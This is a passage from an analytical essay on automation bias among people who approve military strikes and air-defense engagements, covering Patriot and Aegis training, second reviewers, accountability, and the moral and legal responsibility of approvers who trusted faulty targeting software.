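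### A planned strike and a missile attack

All the experiments above that compared judging before seeing the advice with judging after seeing it tested civilians, who judged meals, X-rays, criminal cases, lesson plans or faces. The West Point cadets did classify airplanes before receiving advice, but Kahn and colleagues had no group that saw the advice first, so their experiment cannot show whether judging first helped. No published study appears to have made this comparison among people who approve engagements, so applying the procedure to weapons means extrapolating from other tasks.

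| Step | Planned strike on the warehouse | Missile engagement with 45 seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the evidence | Read the file with the software's label hidden | About 15 seconds on speed, altitude, course and transponder reply |
| Record a judgment | Identification, confidence and main reason | One button: friendly, unknown or hostile |
| See the recommendation | Full recommendation with its sources | The software's label only |
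| Explain any disagreement | Written reasons, then a search for new evidence | About 10 seconds to check the one fact that conflicts most |
| Decide | Approve, reject or send back | Fire or hold |

A planned strike leaves time for the whole procedure. A separate first look at each target would take extra time, but staff could spread the work over the weeks before a campaign. It would add less time if it replaced part of the existing review, as it seems to have done for the radiologists.

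In the missile case, the officer would not write an explanation or give a detailed confidence rating. Judging first would still require a different console, because Patriot shows tracks in green, amber or red before the officer has judged them. Hiding the color for 15 seconds would keep a wrong label from influencing the officer, but it would also delay a correct one while a missile was approaching.

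The remaining seconds may be too few to resolve a disagreement. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022) found that people in a simulated air traffic task who correctly overruled wrong advice took longer than people who gave the same answers without an aid. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved their estimates on average about halfway from their own figure toward the AI's, and the AI's influence appeared stronger under time pressure.

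In automatic mode, the officer has 15 seconds to veto, enough for little more than a first judgment. Designers could make pressing "friendly" block automatic fire at the track until someone lifted the block. The officer would then not have to compare that judgment with the software's and find a separate way to stop the launch. But a mistaken "friendly" could let a real missile through, so the Army would have to measure both that error and mistaken fire at friendly tracks before relying on the button.

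## Do training, second reviewers and personal accountability help?

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Army's board of inquiry criticized the crews' training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment. Repeating a fixed sequence teaches soldiers to do it quickly and reliably, which suits a job like setting up a launcher. But to doubt an automatic system, an operator has to notice that the situation differs from the drill.

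Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews*, call these two abilities routine and adaptive expertise. They rely on the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experts decide under time pressure. Experts notice cues, recognize a pattern they have seen before, recall what they did then, and imagine how it would turn out this time. They rarely compare options. This works only if their experience includes the right patterns. A crew that has seen fast, descending tracks only in missile-attack drills will probably take the next one for a missile, even if it isn't.

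The Army's crew tests also hid gaps in judgment. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, observed that a trainee could pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting an air battle. People who knew Patriot told the researchers that the entry-level certificate for crews was really a "learners permit". Units did much of their practice without an expert who could explain why a decision was good or bad. Scenarios lost their value after about three uses, because trainees recognized them and played to win.

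Crews also had little time to learn:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | about 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | about 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | at least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for long-distance flights | 28 to 40 months |

The Israeli figure includes time as an enlisted operator and long periods of ordinary duty in a unit. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the longer programs are the right length, and they give no error rates for any of the four jobs. The table therefore shows that the US Army was unusually quick to call people qualified, but not how many mistakes longer training would prevent.

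### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues agreed, but warned against simply adding the events of 2003 to the curriculum, because crews would learn to spot that particular false missile and it would no longer surprise them. They wanted crews to practice on varied problems, get immediate feedback from an expert, and learn to expect occasional software errors without distrusting everything the software displays.

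In 2005 and 2006, a Patriot unit trained for a test of new software meant to fix problems seen in the Iraq war. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Hawley and Mares found a better training model in one air-defense battalion, whose soldiers worked through 12 stages with increasingly intense air battles. The battalion expected crews to finish the last stage within 270 days of arriving, but the researchers doubted that this was long enough. They also give no figures on whether its crews caught more of the system's errors.

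Thirteen years after the report on training, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers for the Army (*Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, 2019). The soldiers ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, averaging 6.9. Automation bias came seventh, at 3.0. Most soldiers said the Army stressed the dangers of automation bias so heavily in training that they would not simply go along with the system when deciding whether to fire.

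Training had come to include warnings about automation bias. It is less clear whether the warnings worked, because the soldiers were judging their own resistance to the bias and nobody tested it by planting wrong recommendations. Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists, worried more about the bias than other soldiers did, although the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. Highly experienced soldiers also said operators could rely too much on the system for tasks other than firing.

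Drzymala and colleagues identified six skills that supervisory control of Patriot requires: coordinating as a crew, making decisions, interpreting data, maintaining situation awareness, operating the system and staying vigilant. Vigilance is hard to practice at home, because crews seldom monitor the system for long stretches until they deploy, when they typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time. The Army still taught and graded system operation mainly as a set of procedures. Soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, often during deployments.

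The researchers proposed seven changes, including teaching why the system behaves as it does and grading the six skills directly, rather than only checking whether the crew hit the missile and spared the friendly aircraft. They also recommended formal training in crew coordination, which Hawley and Mares had suggested in 2007. In 2019, many crews were still learning by trial and error how to divide their tasks. None of these publications compares crews trained the old way with crews trained the new way, so the evidence that the old training was flawed is stronger than the evidence that the new training works better.

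### Practice with failures

Laboratory experiments provide more direct evidence that training can help. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people on the simulated life-support system described earlier. All of them learned that the diagnostic software could be wrong, but only some saw it fail during training. Those who had seen failures later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis. Their checking was still sometimes incomplete, however, and the experiment was small. The result is consistent with the later experiment, in which students who had met an early wrong diagnosis were less likely to accept another.

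Teaching people about automation bias can also help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that such training reduced commission errors (following wrong recommendations) but not omission errors (missing problems the software didn't flag). A possible reason is that trained people know to check a recommendation but have no cue to start checking when an alert is missing. An approver with this training might question a proposed strike on a warehouse more carefully, yet still overlook a clinic that the software failed to flag.

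General warnings tell operators that the software can fail. It is more useful to know when it fails. Suppose Patriot's software is wrong about 20% of tracks during radar interference, which affects 4% of tracks, and about 0.2% of the rest. Overall, it is wrong about 1% of the time, but four-fifths of its errors occur during interference. Now take two operators who are equally good at telling right classifications from wrong ones (a d' of 2), consider both kinds of mistake equally bad, and set their criteria to make as few errors as possible:

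| What the operator knows | Share of the software's errors caught |
|---|---|
| The software is wrong 1% of the time | about 10% |
| The error rates with and without interference | about 50% |

The second operator is suspicious mainly of the few tracks that warrant it, and rejects only about 5% of the correct classifications made during interference. This operator has no better eyesight than the first and is no more suspicious on average.

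Hawley and colleagues recommend this kind of training, which they call training for situation-specific trust. Developers would have to test the software until it failed, find out why, and tell crews honestly what they found. Patriot crews received no such warning before the 2003 war. The researchers were unsure whether even well-prepared operators could apply this knowledge during an engagement, and left the question for future research.

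### Patriot and Aegis

If training and habits matter this much, organizations with similar machines should get different results. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can identify tracks, recommend engagements and fire automatically unless someone stops them.

In their account, the Army relied more on automation and the Navy more on people. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and its training drilled quick reactions. Even in semi-automatic mode, a Patriot operator confirmed an attack on a misidentified track. In the Navy, several sailors take part in identifying each aircraft and can do so manually, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for querying transponders might not be working.

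The manual is weaker evidence than it looks. The same passage says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who followed it would know that the equipment could fail but would still treat silence as a sign of hostility. The manual is also more than 30 years old, and it doesn't show whether crews followed it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita acknowledge that the Vincennes disaster happened despite the Navy's emphasis on human judgment.

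USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet a month after the study appeared. The War Zone quotes the investigators as finding "deficient unit and force watchstander proficiency", meaning that people on watch across the strike group were not skilled enough. The crew wrongly believed that its identification equipment worked, an error the 1991 manual should have prevented. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser and the carrier were apart for nearly 60% of their time at sea.

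According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy had already concluded, after more than ten years of research prompted by the Vincennes disaster, that Aegis crews needed practice in adapting to ambiguous situations and working as a team. After the Gettysburg shootdown, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the state of the equipment and the group's proficiency. He added that an accurate assessment would have inspired "a questioning attitude".

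The Navy's approach may still be better than the Army's despite this one shootdown. More than 30 Navy warships had taken part in sustained combat operations, and a fair comparison would require knowing how many doubtful tracks each service's crews faced and how often they fired. But the shootdown does show that a service's written doctrine is a poor guide to how skeptical a particular crew will be. The Navy has since begun 15 training initiatives, but the published accounts don't include any results from them.

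### A second reviewer

Two studies cast doubt on whether requiring two people to approve each attack would reduce errors. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs of students were just as likely as students working alone to miss events that an automated aid did not announce, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Mosier and colleagues got a similar result with professional pilots in 2001, when two-person crews did no better than pilots flying alone.

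People may put in less effort when they share a task, an effect called social loafing. In experiments by Manzey's group in Berlin, people who believed a partner was monitoring the same automatic process checked it less than people who were solely responsible for it. Skitka had suspected the same effect when a person shares work with a computer. Each reviewer of a target can reasonably expect the other to catch a mistake, and if both do, neither looks closely.

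Two reviewers who read the same screen are not independent, even if both are diligent. Suppose half of wrong proposals show a clue on the screen, and the other half can be recognized only with information that is not on it. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the first kind and none of the second.

| Who reviews | Errors with a visible clue caught | Other errors caught | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
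| One careful reviewer | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Two careful reviewers with the same screen | 96% | 0% | 48% |
| Two reviewers with the same screen, each catching only 60% of visible clues | 84% | 0% | 42% |
| One careful reviewer, and one with a separate source who catches 40% of both kinds | 88% | 40% | 64% |

In the third row, sharing the work makes the reviewers slightly lazier, and the second person then adds almost nothing. The reviewer in the last row adds much more, despite being worse at spotting visible clues. The figures for two people with the same screen are optimistic, because a misleading image is likely to fool both of them. A second veto also means that more sound proposals are refused. If each reviewer independently refuses 5% of them, together they refuse almost 10%.

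A useful second reviewer would therefore have different information and decide before hearing the first reviewer's answer. For Gettysburg, that reviewer could have been someone on the carrier with the list of jets still in the air.

The second person must also be willing to object. Crew resource management, which airlines use widely, trains crews to share information, divide work and back each other up. Hawley and Mares report Army research in which this training significantly improved aircrew performance. It also worked about as well as keeping the same people together, which matters in units where crew members often move on. These findings support training teams more than simply adding a person, although flying an aircraft differs from approving a target.

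### Accountability for checking

People often think more carefully when they expect to justify themselves. Wilkins, in an Arizona State University thesis, cites experiments from the 1980s in which accountability reduced certain biases and led to more complex thinking, but notes that few researchers have studied accountability in work with automation.

The main experiment is in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), also by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Both kinds of accountability gave them a reason to care whether the computer was right. An officer who is accountable for the number of targets processed in a shift has no such reason and may check the computer's output less.

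The result for professionals is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. A second look at the data showed that pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may improve checking, or conscientious people may both check more and feel more accountable. Pilots already know that their passengers' lives depend on them, so telling them they are accountable may add little. The same is probably true of many people who approve attacks.

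The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think harder mainly when they know about it before deciding, do not know what answer the audience wants, and expect to explain how they decided. When people know what answer the audience wants, they tend to give that answer. An approver whose commander plainly wants more strikes may feel very accountable and approve more of them.

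Threats of punishment could also change how readily approvers authorize attacks without improving their judgment. Approvers punished only for wrong attacks can protect themselves by refusing more proposals, including sound ones, while those punished only for missed threats can do so by approving more. To encourage checking, a commander could tell approvers before a shift that reviewers will ask what evidence supported randomly chosen approvals and refusals. The reviewers should compare the answers with a record of what information each approver opened, because some pilots in the 1998 study remembered warning signs that had never appeared.

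The student experiments do not show that such reviews would work in combat. The students could check the computer against gauges that were always right, and no commander was pressing them for a particular answer. Accountability for accuracy is promising enough to test in planned strikes, where an approver has time and can get other evidence. It can do much less for a Patriot officer who has 15 seconds to veto a launch and only a misleading symbol as evidence.

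## Is an approver who lacked awareness still responsible?

An officer who fires at a friendly jet because the console shows a missile has still approved the shot. The evidence on alertness, trust and time suggests an argument for not blaming that officer automatically:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they knew what they were doing and had control over it.
2. People who approve attacks often lack the knowledge, the control or both.
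3. Therefore, the fact that someone approved an attack does not by itself show that they deserve blame for the outcome.

An approver may still be at fault, but an investigator has to find out more than who pressed the button to establish that. How often approvers lack knowledge or control matters mainly for policy. If they rarely lacked either, a commander could presume that whoever approved a wrong attack was at fault and look for exceptions. That presumption would be unfair if approvers commonly lacked one or the other.

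### Are knowledge and control necessary?

Some kinds of responsibility do not require awareness. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to approaching enemy fighters, so Ramos authorized the platoon to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander, "it was my decision and my responsibility". An officer can owe an explanation and accept the consequences in this way without being to blame. No software recommended that engagement, so targeting software did not create the problem of approvers who have good reasons but are mistaken.

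Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives an example that seems to separate responsibility from control. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles the launch more safely. Kahn writes that the pilot is still responsible. But if the computer crashed the jet while the pilot followed the manual, it would be strange to blame the pilot. The pilot can fairly be held responsible for monitoring the launch, which the pilot does control.

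The premise about control therefore holds up well for blame, but the part about knowledge is too strong. People blame a driver who reverses without looking, even though the driver does not know that a child is behind the car. The premise should say that the person knew, or was at fault for not knowing.

### The case that approval is often nominal

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, cataloged 28 air-defense systems and examined the crews' role in several disasters. They argue that to have real control over an attack, a person must understand how the system picks targets and where it fails, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinize the system's choice and abort the attack. In their view, operators of modern air-defense systems often cannot meet these conditions and are unintentionally set up to fail.

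One of their cases is Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian crew shot down near Tehran on January 8, 2020, killing all 176 people on board. The crew used a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system that was probably not connected to the wider radar network. They had heard repeated warnings of incoming cruise missiles, could not reach their superiors, and had about ten seconds to decide. The plane's speed, altitude and route all suggested an airliner, but that was hard to work out so quickly while expecting an attack.

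Legal requirements for human approval may do little to ensure real judgment. A US law from 1987 forbids ballistic missile defenses from using lethal fire without an "affirmative human decision". Bode and Watts note that nobody has defined the phrase, and they cite Hawley's complaint that little more than a "warm body" at the console satisfies it.

Other researchers make a similar claim about software that proposes targets. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) argues that adding a person at the end of the process gives only a "nominal appearance" of control, partly because it draws attention away from earlier choices about data. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) adds that incentives and opaque software undermine oversight even when it formally meets the rules.

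*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when a system fails, despite having had only limited control over it, while the technology's reputation is protected. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's main examples are a nuclear accident and a plane crash. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor and made a partial meltdown worse. But the control room had no direct reading of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters that started the accident. Early headlines blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose until the plane stalled, and 228 people died. The stall warning stopped at the steepest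 angles and restarted whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, which was the right action. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this plane.

These cases show that control can be nominal and blame misplaced. They don't show how often, because Bode and Watts selected disasters and Elish selected accidents that fit the concept. One of Bode and Watts's cases, USS Vincennes, suggests the opposite, because the correct altitude was on a console in front of the captain's adviser. (They write that the instruments correctly showed the airliner descending, but it was climbing.) Elish studies public perception, mainly in the United States, not legal liability or weapons.

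A person in a moral crumple zone can still be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognize her, and Uber's setup disabled the car's standard emergency braking. The safety driver may have been watching television on a phone. Uber and the driver could both have been at fault, Uber for building a dangerous system and the driver for neglecting the job.

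Operators sometimes escape blame, too. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Military practice also varies. The Navy cleared the captain of the Vincennes, while an Army board wanted to reprimand the Patriot tactical director.

### The case that approvers can still refuse

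Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, describes the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. In 1983 a warning system reported incoming American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm and did not respond with force. In more ordinary cases, the sonar personnel also rejected most wrong cues, and American officials reportedly called off the boarding of the Chinese ship.

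Kahn adds that armed forces have unusual power over the people who use their equipment. They can test the equipment, choose its operators, train them rigorously and write the procedures. They already assign responsibility when ships run aground or planes crash, and Kahn expects them to do the same for autonomous systems. All of this would be pointless if approvers could never exercise judgment.

However, Kahn also calls the human in the loop a false comfort, and Bode and Watts say training is necessary but not a complete solution. Both accounts imply that an approver's ability to judge depends on conditions that others largely control. They differ mainly on whether armies can provide those conditions. Armies clearly can for a planned strike with hours to spare, but it is doubtful that any training would be enough for a 15-second veto. An essay in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that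 a person in the loop makes the results worse in some tasks, such as defending a ship faster than a human can react.

The premise that approvers often lack knowledge or control is therefore well supported for fast air defense and plausible for long target lists that staff clear in seconds. It isn't true of approval in general. Petrov was able to refuse on one night, but another officer may have had worse information or less time.

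### When ignorance is the approver's own fault

Philosophers call ignorance culpable when the person is to blame for being ignorant. To blame an approver for failing to check, an investigator would have to establish that:

- the approver could have checked;
- the approver had reason to check;
- the failure was the approver's own, and not the result of orders, staffing or equipment.

To blame the approver for the wrong attack, and not just for carelessness, the investigator would also need to show that a check would probably have revealed the error.

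An officer who has ten minutes to review a target but spends nine of them on the phone is at fault for having only one minute left. An officer whose commander allows only one minute for each target is much less at fault. The second officer can still object or send the entry back, but the worse the consequences of objecting would be, the weaker the case for blame.

An approver can also be at fault for an earlier decision. An officer who hides a lapsed qualification and takes a shift anyway may be to blame for a wrong attack, even if they could no longer have understood the proposal when it appeared. The case is different when the institution has declared someone competent who is not. According to an account that Bode and Watts cite, the person who made the decision in the 2003 Tornado shootdown was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. The Army had put that officer in the position,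 and a beginner often can't tell what their training left out.

The hardest case is an approver who looks at the contrary evidence without taking it in, as some students did in the life-support experiment. Coco notes that automation bias can be unconscious. The case for blame is weak if careful, well-trained people who are trying hard make the same mistake, because more effort would probably not have prevented it. A mistake is not excusable just because it is common, since many drivers speed and still deserve their fines.

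### Negligence is not usually a war crime

Carelessness can make an attack unlawful without making anyone a war criminal. Under international humanitarian law, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine this duty of precaution in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* and argue that targeting software may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. A state can breach the duty because its staff were rushed or sloppy, but convicting an individual usually requires proof of that person's state of mind.

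Coco sets out the standards for the crime of attacking civilians. The table shows how they apply to an officer who approves a strike on a building full of civilians.

| State of mind | What the officer thinks | International Criminal Court | Broader "wilful" standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | "There are civilians inside, and I want to hit them." | Enough | Enough |
| Knowledge | "There are only civilians inside, but I'll approve it to meet my quota." | Probably enough, though scholars disagree | Enough |
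| Recklessness | "There may well be only civilians inside, but I'll take the chance." | Generally not enough | Enough |
| Negligence | Nothing, though a careful officer would have wondered | Not enough | Not enough |

The broader standard comes from a Red Cross commentary on the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed it. Even under that standard, an approver who had no reason to doubt the software is not guilty.

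Automation bias therefore tends to help the defense at the International Criminal Court, because an officer who trusted the machine did not know that the people in the building were civilians. One proposal for narrowing this gap would treat willful blindness as knowledge. It would cover an officer who realizes that the building is very probably civilian and avoids confirming it to be able to deny knowing later. Coco reported in 2023 that no case at the court had endorsed this reading, and that the prosecution might still be unable to prove intent.

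Bo (2025) wrote in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with AI-enabled targeting. Bo expects the law to move toward punishing people who fail to supervise or who take foreseeable risks. That would make more approvers liable, and Bo warns that courts could wrongly hold operators responsible for "forced errors", mistakes that earlier flaws in the system made inevitable.

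Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that judges adapt two sets of rules rather than use strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. One is command responsibility, which covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The other covers people who help others commit crimes. One difficulty is that command responsibility normally requires a crime by a subordinate, so if an approver made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

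An armed force can still discipline people for negligence, retrain an approver, or remove a commander for poor judgment without proving a war crime.

### What averages prove, and about whom

Some of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis in the life-support experiment had opened every reading they needed, and others had not. The overall error rate does not separate the two groups. An average can show that a task is hard, but neither it nor an awareness score can show whether a particular approver tried.

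The same averages are much more useful for judging the people who set the conditions. Suppose a headquarters reviews 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong. At the current pace, approvers catch 70% of the errors, so 15 wrong attacks go ahead. With twice as long for each target, they would catch 90%, and five would go ahead. A commander who has seen these figures can foresee that keeping the current pace will add about ten wrong attacks, even though no approver can foresee which errors they will miss.

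That foresight doesn't automatically make the commander blameworthy, because slowing down might let an enemy kill more people than the ten attacks would. But the commander must have weighed that risk and cannot treat each mistake as an individual approver's lapse. A commander's bad decision about pace also does not excuse an approver who ignored a warning they had time to read.

Other people had made several of the important choices in the Patriot shootdowns long before the crews fired. Bode and Watts cite a British inquiry which found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles from around the world rather than the known threat from Iraq. They also quote the Defense Science Board, which was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, even though it had performed poorly in many training exercises. The crew that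 fired at the Tornado had about a minute and could do nothing about either problem.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, make a similar point about the school in Minab. In a documentary, a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency said that the agency required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that many records went unreviewed for longer. The analyst said that staff repeatedly warned their superiors, and that the leadership considered the upkeep of the records acceptable. Woodcock and Dorsey conclude that commanders should have known of the risk.

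This is one person's testimony. If accurate, it supports blaming leaders who knew the database was going stale more than the person who approved the strike, who may not have known about the warnings. A court cannot convict an approver by attributing an analyst's knowledge to them, although the agency as a whole can be at fault for keeping that knowledge from the approver.

### One approval under three conditions

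Suppose the warehouse on the officer's screen actually holds grain, and displaced families sleep there. A report from the day before mentions both the grain and the families. The software recommends an attack, the officer approves it, and the families die. The strike was planned in advance, so the officer could have waited without any disadvantage. The versions of this case differ only in the officer's access to the report.

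| Where the report was | Could the officer have known? | Who is at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| In the open file, with ten minutes to read it | Yes | The officer, if they skipped it |
| In a database the officer could not search | No, unless something else raised a doubt | Whoever knew about the missing link and could have fixed it |
| On the screen for five seconds before the decision was due | Perhaps | Possibly the officer, and possibly whoever set the limit |

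Three officers can press the same button to approve an attack and bear different responsibility for it. One who never opened the report was negligent but, under the court's standard, did not commit the crime of attacking civilians. One who read and understood it knew who was inside and could face prosecution for approving the attack anyway. One who read it carefully but failed to take it in is harder to blame.

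If a report was hidden from the officer, who checked everything available, the approval was a blameless mistake. It was not blameless if the screen warned that the file was out of date, because the officer then had a reason to send the entry back, even without being able to read the hidden report.

In five seconds, an officer reading at an ordinary speed of about four words a second could read some 20 words. That is enough for "grain store, families sleeping inside" but not for a 400-word report, which would take about 100 seconds. An officer who runs out of time knows that they haven't finished reading. If they could have put the entry on hold but approved it anyway, they chose to attack without knowing what the rest said, which was arguably reckless. If the commander had forbidden holds to keep up the pace, much of the blame belongs to the commander.

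A Patriot officer with the same five seconds and a possible missile on the screen is in a different position, because holding fire could also kill people. That officer might mistakenly fire at a friendly jet and still have made a reasonable decision.
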